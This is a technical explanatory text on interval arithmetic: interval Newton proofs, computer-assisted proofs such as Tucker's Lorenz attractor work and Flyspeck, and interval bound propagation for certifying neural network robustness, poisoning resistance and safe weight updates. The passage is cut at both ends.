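| 2. Mean value form | The formula and n partial derivatives | With the square of the width | Smooth formulas on narrow boxes | Every variable adds its own excess |
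| 3. Affine arithmetic | Each operation processes all the noise symbols involved | With the square of the width | Long calculations with mostly linear steps | The number of symbols keeps growing |
| 4. Taylor model of degree d | Up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients per quantity | Remainder with the power d + 1, range usually with the square | Large terms that cancel | The number of coefficients explodes |
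| 5. Splitting | The cost of another method times the number of pieces | As in the method used on each piece | Wide boxes with few variables | k pieces per variable make kⁿ boxes |
| Change of coordinates or preconditioning | About n³ operations per change | Slows the growth from step to step | Repeated steps, and linear systems with narrow coefficients | Axes become nearly parallel, or wide coefficients mix |

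## Proving that an equation has a solution

Bounds can also prove that an equation has a solution, even if nobody can write it down exactly. For one equation in one unknown, two evaluations may be enough. If the bounds prove that a continuous function is negative at one point and positive at another, the function has a *root*, a point where it equals zero, between them. But this doesn't show whether there is one root or several, and it has no simple counterpart for systems of equations. The interval version of Newton's method overcomes both limitations.

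### The interval Newton step

Newton's method starts from a guess c for a root of f and follows the tangent at c to the point where it crosses zero. The new guess, c − f(c)/f′(c), is usually much better than the old one, but this isn't guaranteed. The interval version uses all the slopes on an interval X instead of the single slope at c.

Suppose X contains a root x. By the mean value theorem, which also gave us the mean value form,

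0 = f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c)

for some ξ in X, so x = c − f(c)/f′(ξ). Let F′(X) again be an interval that encloses the derivative on X. If it does not contain zero, every root in X lies in

N(X) = c − f(c) ÷ F′(X).

For x² − 2 on [1, 2], take the midpoint c = 1.5, where the function is 0.25. The derivative 2x lies in [2, 4], so

N(X) = 1.5 − 0.25 ÷ [2, 4] = 1.5 − [0.0625, 0.125] = [1.375, 1.4375].

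This interval lies inside [1, 2], which proves that there is exactly one root. Moving left from 1.5, the function starts at 0.25 and falls by at least 2 per unit, so it must reach zero by 1.375. The bound on the slope holds all the way there, because 1.375 is still in [1, 2]. The function has no second root in [1, 2] because it only rises there. By the same argument, if F′(X) excludes zero and N(X) lies inside X, then any differentiable function of one variable has exactly one root in X.

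A second step, starting from [1.375, 1.4375], gives about [1.41406, 1.41442], and a third gives an interval about 7 × 10⁻⁹ wide. Repeated halving would need about 27 steps to get that far. Near a root, the width after each Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the width before it, until rounding limits how narrow the interval can get.

If N(X) and X have no point in common, X contains no root, because any root in X must also lie in N(X). For f(x) = x² − x on [1.6, 2.6], the natural interval extension gives [−0.04, 5.16], which contains 0 and so does not rule out a root. The Newton step uses f(2.1) = 2.31 and slopes in [2.2, 4.2], and gives [1.05, 1.55]. This interval does not overlap [1.6, 2.6], so f has no root in [1.6, 2.6].

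If the two intervals overlap only partly, the program keeps the intersection and repeats the step or, if the interval hardly shrinks, cuts it in half. When F′(X) contains zero, division can produce two separate pieces. For x² − 2 on [−2, 2] with c = 0, the slopes lie in [−4, 4], and the step leaves [−2, −0.5] and [0.5, 2]. One more step on each piece proves that it contains exactly one root.

The test can never confirm a root such as x = 1 for (x − 1)², where the curve touches zero without crossing it. The derivative is zero there, so F′(X) always contains zero. Adding 10⁻³⁰ to the function removes the root, but a calculation with rounded bounds may give the same result for both functions.

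### Several equations at once

Moore demonstrates the method for two unknowns with the system

x₁² − x₂² + 1 = 0 and x₁x₂ − 1 = 0

on the box [0, 0.9] × [1.1, 2]. The partial derivatives take the place of the slope, so each step has to solve a small system of linear equations with interval coefficients. Starting from the corner (0.9, 1.1), one step shows that any solution in the box must lie in [0.49, 0.91] × [1.168, 1.61].

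Eldon Hansen's variant moves from the corner to the unknown solution along the edges of a box, changing one coordinate at a time. Some partial derivatives then depend on a known coordinate instead of an interval. In this example, the number 0.9 replaces the interval [0, 0.9] in one coefficient, and the result shrinks to [0.491, 0.875] × [1.168, 1.61].

The first result extends to 0.91, just outside the original box, so it does not show that a solution exists. Hansen's slightly improved result lies inside the box, which proves that there is one.

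The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which holds for boxes as well as for single intervals. For each point x in the box, let A be the matrix of average partial derivatives along the line segment from the starting point c to x, so that f(x) = f(c) + A(x − c). The function that takes x to c − A⁻¹f(c) is continuous, and the Newton step encloses all its values. If the enclosure lies inside the box, then by Brouwer's theorem the function leaves some point x unchanged. At that point x = c − A⁻¹f(c), which rearranges to f(x) = 0. The solution is also unique, because the interval matrix of partial derivatives on the whole box contains only invertible matrices.

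### From numbers to functions

The unknown can also be a whole function. Moore's example is the differential equation y″ = t² + y², with y = 0 at t = 0 and t = 1. Take any continuous function y whose values lie between −1 and 0, and let z be the function with z″ = t² + y² that is zero at both ends. Since y² lies in [0, 1], z″ lies between t² and t² + 1. Integrating twice shows that

(t⁴ − t)/12 + (t² − t)/2 ≤ z(t) ≤ (t⁴ − t)/12.

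Both bounds lie between −0.17 and 0, so the step from y to z maps every function in the band between −1 and 0 to a function in that band. By Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces of functions, the step leaves some function in the band unchanged, and this function solves the equation. The bounds also show that the solution's slope at t = 0 lies between −7/12 and −1/12. Repeating the step on the narrower band gives tighter bounds on the solution.

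Larger proofs often start with an approximate solution from ordinary numerical methods, then use bounds to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Other proofs use enclosures to follow whole sets of solutions. The best-known of these is about the Lorenz attractor.

### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a crude model of the atmosphere with three variables:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

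In simulations of Lorenz's equations, almost every starting point moves towards the same butterfly-shaped set, and trajectories that start close together soon separate. But a simulation follows only a few trajectories for a limited time, with rounding errors that grow quickly, so it cannot rule out that the motion eventually settles into a very long cycle. Mathematicians understood a simplified geometric model of the flow, and in 1998 Steven Smale's list of problems for the next century included the question of whether Lorenz's equations behave like that model. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that they do, apart from one difference in how the flow stretches.

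Tucker considered the points where trajectories cross the plane z = 27 from above. The *return map* takes each point to the next one on the same trajectory, which reduces a continuous motion in three dimensions to repeated jumps in a plane. Tucker needed a region of the plane that the return map sends into itself. To find one, the program started with a small square and enclosed all the points to which the map could send it. It then added every grid square that this enclosure touched, and did the same for each new square. The process stopped after 7,260 squares with sides of 1/128. The equations are symmetric, so a mirror image of these squares supplied the other half of the region without further computation.

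To follow a square through space, the program moved it in short steps from one plane to the next. For each step, it placed a box around the expected path, bounded the velocity everywhere in the box, and checked that no trajectory could leave through the sides before reaching the next plane. It then enclosed the points of arrival in a rectangle and started the next step from that rectangle.

Adding intervals adds their widths, so a direct version of this calculation could never shrink a rectangle, even where the true flow contracts. Tucker's program therefore usually followed only the corners, after checking from the signs of the partial derivatives that the corners determined the extreme positions. It also split any rectangle that grew too wide, which limited the wrapping effect.

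The program also had to prove that nearby trajectories separate. It gave each square a *cone*, a range of directions at least 5 degrees wide, and computed intervals containing the partial derivatives of the return map. These bounds had to show that the map sends every direction in a square's cone into the cone at the point where the trajectory lands. When they did not, the program widened the cone and repeated the affected calculations.

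Finally, the return map had to stretch small distances in these directions. To Tucker's surprise, it did not do so everywhere, and in one region the computed lower bound on the stretching factor was only about 0.12. But trajectories that arrive there have just passed close to the origin, where the flow stretches distances strongly. Another program multiplied the factors along each route and proved that a short segment leaving a chosen central region grows by a factor of at least 2.79 before it returns.

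This factor has to exceed 2 because trajectories on either side of the origin go to different wings of the butterfly, which can cut a segment of starting points in two. If the segment more than doubles in length before each cut, the longer piece is always longer than the segment was before it stretched. The pieces therefore keep growing until one stretches across the central region, and its later returns spread over the whole attractor. Typical trajectories therefore cannot settle into a cycle.

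The numerical method fails near the origin because the flow becomes arbitrarily slow and some trajectories never leave. Tucker stopped the computation at a small cube around the origin and proved, using a long analysis and two small programs, that a slight change of coordinates makes the flow inside almost exactly linear. The program used the resulting formulas to find where each rectangle leaves the cube, then resumed the interval calculation. The whole computation took about 100 hours on 20 workstations. Because the conditions hold with some margin, the attractor also persists under small changes to the coefficients 10, 28 and 8/3.

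The same methods can prove that individual cycles exist within the attractor, even though typical trajectories do not settle into them. *A database of rigorous and high-precision periodic orbits of the Lorenz model* (Barrio, Dena and Tucker) gives the starting points of such cycles to 1,000 digits and uses intervals of size 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to prove that each cycle exists.

### Checking the program

A reader of Tucker's proof has to trust the program as well as the mathematics. Immler (2018) recounts in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* that Tucker found and fixed some bugs in the program. The program also relied on PROFIL/BIAS, and in the 2021 benchmark of interval libraries, BIAS returned a wrong interval for one mixed expression. This is a good reason to repeat the computation with other software, though it does not show that the Lorenz proof contains an error.

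Immler did so with a new program written in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. Isabelle/HOL checked a proof that the program always returns correct enclosures. The program used affine arithmetic instead of plain intervals and merged Tucker's squares into 400 larger pieces. It confirmed the region, the cones and the stretching factors in six and a half hours on 22 processor cores, using 132 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for Tucker's original program on a different machine.

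The check covered only part of the theorem. Immler assumed Tucker's formulas for the cube around the origin and left the final argument, from the numerical bounds to the existence of the attractor, for later work. The check also depends on the correctness of the software that translates the verified program into a form a computer can run.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%, the density of a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was the work of his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduces the problem from infinite packings to a finite list of possible arrangements around one ball, and a computer then excludes every arrangement that might be denser.

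This requires many inequalities about the volumes and angles of small solids, often tetrahedra. A tetrahedron has six edges, so a typical inequality has six variables, each an edge length that ranges over an interval. The program evaluates the inequality on a box of lengths and splits the box wherever the bounds are too loose. This method proves a bound on a function's range, whereas the Newton test proves that a solution exists.

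The referees could not check all the computations, so Hales started the Flyspeck project, which completed a formal proof in 2014. For this project, Alexey Solovyev implemented interval calculations inside the proof assistant HOL Light. Immler points out that these calculations use only HOL Light's basic rules of inference. Readers therefore do not have to trust a separate translation into executable code.

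### Recent proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid with viscosity, and the Euler equations describe a fluid without it. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) proves that the same initial state can lead to infinitely many Leray–Hopf solutions, even with no outside force. These solutions may be rough, but they must satisfy a condition on their energy. *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler with C^(1,1/3−) Velocity I* (2026) lists the nonuniqueness result among recent proofs that use interval arithmetic.

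The proof uses a flow that keeps its shape while its scale grows with the square root of time t. The computer-assisted part establishes that such a flow exists exactly and has an unstable direction, in which a small disturbance grows like a positive power of t. The disturbance vanishes at t = 0, so the disturbed and undisturbed flows start in the same state but then separate. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) uses the same idea, again with computer assistance, for flows that are symmetric about an axis and do not rotate around it.

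A related question is whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, a point where some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes how mathematicians computed an approximate singular flow for an Euler fluid with a boundary, then proved that an exact one stays close to it. Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, set out to do the same without a boundary. They found a candidate with a neural network and replaced it with piecewise polynomials, which are easier to bound. They then used the interval library Arb to bound the *residual*, the amount by which the candidate fails to satisfy the equations. The residual was on the order of 10⁻³ at its largest and 10⁻⁵ in root mean square.

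A small residual does not prove that an exact solution is nearby. For example, x² + 10⁻⁶ is only a millionth at x = 0, but it has no real root. The residual corresponds to f(c) in the Newton step, and the proof also needs a counterpart to the condition that the slope stays away from zero. For the fluid, that counterpart is a proof that the candidate is stable. Duruisseaux and colleagues reduced that proof to a long but finite list of numerical estimates, most of which they had not yet certified in September 2026. The proof assistant Lean checks key steps of the algebra, but it does not check the separate Julia programs that compute the numerical bounds with Arb.

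Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy use of AI, that singularities can form in the three-dimensional Euler equations without an outside force, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. The Navier–Stokes proof starts from a numerical approximation and shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Both results have formal proofs in Lean.

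## Passing intervals through a neural network

A program can evaluate a trained neural network on intervals, as it can any other formula. Researchers first did this in the 1990s, with networks of only a few units and for a purpose unrelated to adversarial perturbations.

### From readable rules to robustness proofs

Because neural networks were hard to interpret, some researchers tried to translate them into if-then rules. Most of their methods turned each unit into its own rule, which works badly when single units have no clear meaning. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun instead used a method called *validity interval analysis* to prove rules about the network as a whole.

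The method gives every unit an interval that must contain its value. To prove the rule "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", the program assumes the rule is false by restricting the output to an interval of values that mean "not C". It then narrows the other intervals, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. Each step uses linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If the constraints contradict each other, no input in the box can lead to "not C", which proves the rule.

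Thrun tested this on a network that modelled a robot arm and had four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs. The rules described which joint angles kept the arm clear of the table. One rule set only upper limits on two angles, 90.5° and 27.3°, and covered 17.1% of all configurations. But the provable boxes became very small near the border between safe and unsafe positions. On average, the first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the configurations, and the first 10,000 84.4%. Thrun noted that the method analysed each layer separately, which made the intervals too wide and could prevent it from confirming correct rules.

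The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella as the start of network verification. Their program replaced the network with a coarser version whose possible outputs included all those of the original, and a solver checked whether these outputs stayed within given limits. If the solver found a violation that did not occur in the original network, the program made the coarser version more precise and tried again. The study used a robot-arm network with three hidden units and 141 training examples.

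decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a review of the paper, raised two doubts. First, an output can be kept within limits without any proof, by cutting it off at those limits. Second, it was unclear what the method could offer for classification, where the answer is a label and not a number. Using the margin between two logits as the output removes both doubts. The margin is a number whose sign decides the label, and cutting it off at zero would not make a wrong answer right.

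In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) applied interval methods to larger networks, the 45 that make up ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 hidden units. Their program, ReluVal, checked 15 requirements on how these networks respond to whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. It was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, the leading verifier of the time, which relied on a logic solver. Plain intervals gave bounds that were too loose for these checks, so ReluVal also kept linear formulas for the bounds where it could and otherwise split the input box.

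Wang and colleagues also computed bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and two layers of 512 units. For 39.4% of 5,000 randomly chosen test images, they proved that changing each pixel by up to 5 grey levels could not change the network's answer. ReluVal rounds every bound outward to account for rounding errors. The comparison with Reluplex showed that such errors had led Reluplex to report some false adversarial examples.

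*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought abstract interpretation to neural network verification. Abstract interpretation is a general theory for analysing programs that replaces a complicated set of possible values with a simpler shape containing it. The AI2 analyser could use boxes or zonotopes as the shape, and it handled image networks with up to 53,000 units. The perturbation was a change of lighting, in which each pixel already close to white could brighten independently of the others. For one image of the digit 8, this affected 84 pixels and allowed more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images.

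The test used ten images of digits and six limits on the brightening, which made 60 claims. On a network with nine layers of 200 units, boxes proved 11 claims, all for the two smallest limits, and zonotopes proved 43. For colour photographs and a network of the same shape, boxes proved 25 claims and zonotopes proved 35.

These were ordinary networks, trained without regard to interval bounds. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, made such bounds part of the training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that suitable training can make even plain boxes tight. They also named the method *interval bound propagation* (IBP). The largest of their three standard networks had 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters.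 They trained a larger one on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and certified 6.13% of the test images against changes of one grey level. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

The leading methods of certified training all still include plain IBP, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

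### The algorithm

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the box of allowed inputs and computes a new box after each layer. It represents each box by its midpoint and radius for weighted sums and by its endpoints for activation functions, because each form requires less computation for that step.

A linear layer computes Wx + b. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

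where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. To see why, write each input as μⱼ + dⱼ, where dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i then differs from its centre by the sum of the products Wᵢⱼdⱼ. This sum is largest when every dⱼ has its full size and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, and it then equals the sum of the products |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. Midpoint multiplication adds no excess width here, because the weights are exact numbers.

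For an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, IBP converts the box to endpoints, applies the function to each, and converts the result back to centres and radii for the next layer. After the last layer, it compares the bounds with the claim being verified.

Ordinary evaluation of a network multiplies one list of numbers by W in each layer. IBP multiplies two lists, μ by W and r by |W|, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Using lower and upper endpoints throughout would require four products per layer, because positive and negative weights use opposite endpoints. Gowal and colleagues judge it worthwhile to convert between endpoints and the μ and r form, because the matrix products usually take most of the time.

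Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for each unit of a linear layer over the input box, because each input occurs only once in the unit's weighted sum. Together, these bounds form a new box that also contains combinations of unit values that no input in the original box produces, an overestimate known as the wrapping effect.

This can make the bounds useless over several layers. Suppose every unit has 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1, and no added constant. If the inputs all have the same centre and radius r, each weighted sum lies in [−10r, 10r]. The ReLU removes the negative half and leaves an interval of radius 5r. Each layer therefore multiplies the radius by five, so after five layers it is 3,125 times its original size. Independent random changes of size r in the 100 inputs would mostly cancel and typically change the weighted sum by about r.

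### A network that defeats plain intervals

A very small network is enough to show the excess. It has two inputs, the hidden units

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and the output h₁ + h₂. At most one hidden unit is positive at a time, so the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Take the input (0.5, 0.5) and a perturbation radius of 0.1, and suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3.

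Both inputs have the same interval, and so do both hidden units, so the table needs only one line for each stage.

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input | 0.5 | 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] |
| Each weighted sum | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| Each hidden unit | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] |
| Output | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |

The true range of the output is [0, 0.2], since two numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 are at most 0.2 apart. The claim is therefore true, but IBP leaves it undecided because 0.3 lies inside the interval it computes, [0, 0.4]. An output of 0.4 would require x₁ to exceed x₂ by 0.2 and x₂ to exceed x₁ by 0.2 at the same time.

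Both units here are *unstable ReLUs*, meaning their input bounds include both negative and positive values. If the lower bound is at least 0, a ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if the upper bound is at most 0, it always returns 0. In both cases the unit is linear on the box. An unstable ReLU can behave in either way, which is why most of the work in tighter methods goes into handling these units.

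Thrun's backward step would settle the claim. If the output exceeded 0.3, both hidden units would have to exceed 0.1, because neither can exceed 0.2. Then x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both exceed 0.1, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. IBP has no backward step, which is one reason it is so fast. Linear relaxation, which tracks how the units depend on the inputs, also settles the claim.

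### Merging the last layer with the claim

A robustness claim concerns the margin between two of a classifier's logits. If a program bounds each logit separately and then subtracts the intervals, it ignores the fact that both logits depend on the same activations. Because the last layer is usually linear, the program can instead combine the subtraction with that layer and bound the margin directly, which can give a tighter bound with almost no extra computation.

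Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [0, 0.2], the logit of class A is h, and the logit of class B is h − 0.1. Bounding the logits separately gives [0, 0.2] for A and [−0.1, 0.1] for B. The lower bound on the margin, A's logit minus B's, is then 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so these bounds do not establish which class wins. But the margin is h − (h − 0.1), which is 0.1 for every h. If the program simplifies this difference before substituting intervals, it proves that A always wins.

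The same simplification works for any linear last layer. If the logits are Wh + b, the margin of A over B is

(W_A − W_B)h + b_A − b_B,

where W_A and W_B are the rows of W for the two classes. The program subtracts the rows first and then bounds a single weighted sum. For ten classes this takes nine sums, one for each rival of the predicted class. Gowal and colleagues do the same for any claim that is linear in the logits.

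A hidden unit with radius r has weights a and b for the two logits. If the program bounds the logits separately, the unit adds (|a| + |b|)r to the radius of the margin. If the program merges the last layer with the claim, the unit adds |a − b|r. Merging therefore reduces the radius by twice the smaller of |a| and |b|, times r, when a and b have the same sign, and otherwise makes no difference.

Merging does not tighten the margin bound for the network from the first section, because each of its hidden units affects only one logit. At (0.6, 0.2) with a perturbation radius of 0.14, the lower bound on the margin is still −0.14 after merging. The looseness arises earlier, where both hidden units depend on the same inputs, and merging only affects the last layer.

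### Other kinds of layers

*Convolution* is the basic operation of most image networks. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position, so it is a linear layer with many zero weights. Gehr and colleagues give an example in which a 2 by 2 filter moves over a 4 by 4 pixel image. The equivalent matrix has 9 rows and 16 columns, with at most four nonzero entries in each row. A program can avoid building this matrix by applying the filter to the centres, and the same filter with the absolute values of its weights to the radii.

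In their example, the filter has the weights 1, 0, −1 and 2 and the added constant 1. On a patch with the values 0, 4, −1 and 0, the filter outputs 2. If each value may change by up to 0.1, the output interval has radius (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4, so the result lies in [1.6, 2.4].

*Pooling* shrinks an image by replacing each small block of values with one number. Average pooling is linear. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the block, which never falls when a value in the block rises. The output's lower bound is therefore the largest of the lower bounds, and its upper bound is the largest of the upper bounds. For two values in [0, 3] and [1, 2], the maximum lies in [1, 3]. These bounds are exact if the values can vary independently.

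Most activation functions never decrease, so the endpoint rule covers them. GELU, which many language models use, is an exception. This smooth relative of ReLU decreases to about −0.17 at an input near −0.75 and then increases, so a program has to check whether the input interval contains this turning point.

Many deep networks have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. This addition is easy to compute with intervals, but the result doesn't account for both terms depending on the same input. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the layer computes −x/2, the sum is x/2 and lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true range.

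*Normalisation* layers rescale values to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation uses averages fixed during training, so in the finished network it only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, which is easy to bound. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, subtracts the average of the layer's current values and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, so every value appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

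With only two values, x₁ in [3, 5] and x₂ in [0, 2], the first normalised value is always exactly 1. Both its distance from the average and the standard deviation equal (x₁ − x₂)/2. But this quantity ranges over [0.5, 2.5], and dividing the interval by itself gives [0.2, 5]. The result gets worse if the values may be nearly equal, because the divisor's lower bound is then close to zero. (Practical versions add a small constant to prevent division by zero, which limits the bounds but can leave them enormous.)

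*Softmax* turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It computes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. At the end of a classifier a verifier can leave it out, because it does not change which class comes first. Inside a network, rewriting the formula helps. For two scores that both lie in [0, 1], the formula as written gives about [0.18, 1.36], although no result can exceed 1. Dividing numerator and denominator by the numerator gives

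1/(1 + e^(z₂ − z₁)),

in which each score occurs once. The bounds are then about [0.27, 0.73], which is exact. With more scores, each result rises with its own score and falls with the others, so two evaluations still give its exact range on the box.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use softmax in their central operation, *attention*. For each position in a text, attention compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key from every position, by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the output is a weighted average of further lists, called values.

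In a linear layer, one factor of each product is a fixed weight, but in attention both factors depend on the input. The program therefore has to multiply two intervals, which makes the result wider than necessary when the factors are related. For example, when a position is compared with itself, the query and key are computed from the same numbers, much as in x × x.

The weighted average adds another source of excess. Suppose two positions have weights in [0.27, 0.73] and both values are exactly 1. The average must be 1 because the weights add up to 1, but interval arithmetic allows both weights to be small or large together and gives [0.54, 1.46]. A program can correct this by writing the average as v₂ + p₁(v₁ − v₂), where p₁ is the first weight and v₁ and v₂ are the values. It can also intersect the result with the range of the values being averaged, because an average never lies outside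 that range.

These repairs reduce the excess width within one operation. A transformer repeats attention, normalisation and skip connections in every block, and each block starts from the widened box produced by the previous one. The bounds can therefore become too wide to be useful even if the rule for each operation is as tight as possible.

### Changing words instead of pixels

For text, an allowed change usually replaces one word with another, such as a synonym. If each of 50 words has five options, including the original, there are 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, versions of the text. A program cannot try them all, but it can enclose them in a box.

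Language networks first convert each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Suppose "good" may be replaced by "fine" or "great", and the embeddings of "good", "fine" and "great" are (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.4). The smallest box that contains all three is [0.6, 1.0] × [0.1, 0.4]. Each word of the text gets such a box, and IBP passes all the boxes through the network together. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero, no combination of the allowed replacements changes the network's answer.

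The box contains many points that don't correspond to any word, which can make the computed bounds much too wide. For a unit that computes x − 2y, the box gives the interval [0.6 − 0.8, 1.0 − 0.2] = [−0.2, 0.8]. The unit's actual values for the three words are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the exact bounds are [0.2, 0.4].

A program can get these exact bounds by delaying the first box until after the first linear layer. It computes each option's contribution to every unit and records the smallest and largest for each word. Since the words can change independently, the sum of the smallest contributions is the unit's exact lower bound, and the sum of the largest is its exact upper bound. For 50 words with five options each, the program computes 250 contributions per unit instead of checking about 9 × 10³⁴ texts. From the second layer on, it has to use boxes as usual.

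Such a certificate covers only the replacements on the list. To include rephrasing, inserted words or changes in word order, someone would have to find a set that encloses them as well.

### Intervals on the weights

In all these calculations the weights are fixed and the inputs vary. One can also let the weights vary, to cover every network that a training process might produce. If the weights have centres M and radii R, and the inputs again have centres μ and radii r, the rule for a linear layer becomes

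centre Mμ + b and radius |M|r + R|μ| + Rr.

The new terms account for the uncertain weights. Even for a single input, with r = 0, the outputs are now intervals.

This is useful against *data poisoning*, where an attacker changes some of the training data to influence the finished network. Bounds on the inputs to a trained network cannot deal with this attack, because it changes the network itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data forced a network to misclassify chosen inputs. The paper's own method computes a region that contains all the weights that training could produce under any allowed change to the data.

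Training usually starts from chosen weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction, given by the gradient, that reduces the error on some training examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* follows the same steps with sets of weights. At each step it bounds the network's outputs, the gradients and then the new weights, for all the data that the attacker could have supplied. The next step starts from this enlarged set of weights.

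The calculation is easy to follow for a model with one weight w, which predicts wx. Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and the label 2, and an attacker can change the label y to anything between 1.5 and 2.5. Training starts at w = 1, and each step replaces w with

w − 0.5(w − y),

which moves w halfway towards the label. After one step w lies in [1.25, 1.75]. After two steps interval arithmetic gives [1.125, 2.375]. If the model answers "yes" when its prediction is above 2, then for x = 2 the prediction is at least 2.25. The answer is therefore "yes" whatever label the attacker chose.

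The true range after two steps is [1.375, 2.125], so the bounds are already too wide. After ten steps, the computed interval has a width of about 57, while the true width is about 1. The excess width arises because w occurs twice in the update. As in Revol's digital filter, interval arithmetic adds widths where the actual process shrinks old differences. Writing the update as 0.5w + 0.5y solves the problem in this example. For a real network, the gradient depends on all the weights, and no such simple formula is available. Sosnin and colleagues therefore also use mixed-integer programming, which searches through the cases and gives tighter bounds than intervals but takes more computation.

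If the same kind of region covers the removal of any one person's data, it bounds how much that person's data could have influenced a prediction. Some privacy methods hide this influence by adding random noise to a model's predictions, and a proven bound can allow them to add less. The region can also help with requests to delete data, because it bounds how a model trained without those data would behave.

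### Keeping an update inside a safe box

A network's owner may also want to know in advance which changes to the weights are harmless. Updating a network for a new task often damages its performance on an old one, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Retesting the network after every update can take a lot of computation, and the old data may no longer be available.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the current weights in which every network still meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the old task. The region can be a box or a zonotope. The owner may then update the network with any data and any training method. If the new weights fall outside the region, the program moves them to the nearest point inside it.

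For example, a classifier with two weights might answer "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. Its current weights are (1, −0.5), and on the old task it must keep answering "yes" to the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1). If the weights stay in the box [0.8, 1.2] × [−0.7, −0.3], the score for (1, 1) is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the score for (2, 1) is at least 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9, so both answers remain "yes". If training on a new task would move the weights to (0.9, −1.1), the score for (1, 1) would be −0.2 and the answer would change. Using the nearest point in the box, (0.9, −0.7), gives a score of 0.2 instead and keeps the answer "yes".

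The box also excludes harmless updates. The weights (1.5, −1.1) give scores of 0.4 and 1.9, but they lie outside the box, so the program would move them to (1.2, −0.7). A box that contained only the current weights would be safe but would allow no learning. A larger box allows more, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region they can certify. That region may be wide only in directions that do not help with the new task, so they can use measures of each weight's importance, or some data from the new task, to favour more useful directions. When there are several old tasks, the weights have to stay in the region for each of them.

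The tests include image recognition, hate speech detection and adapting a language model to other languages. The method performed as well as or better than the usual ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Its guarantee is partly statistical, because the program computes the region from a limited number of examples. The bounds hold on those examples for every network in the region, but the requirement holds for the old task as a whole only with a stated probability, which depends on the number of examples.

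## Tighter network bounds and exact verification

The network with hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) has output h₁ + h₂, which never exceeds 0.2 for inputs in [0.4, 0.6]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the bounds [0, 0.4], so it cannot prove that the output never exceeds 0.3.

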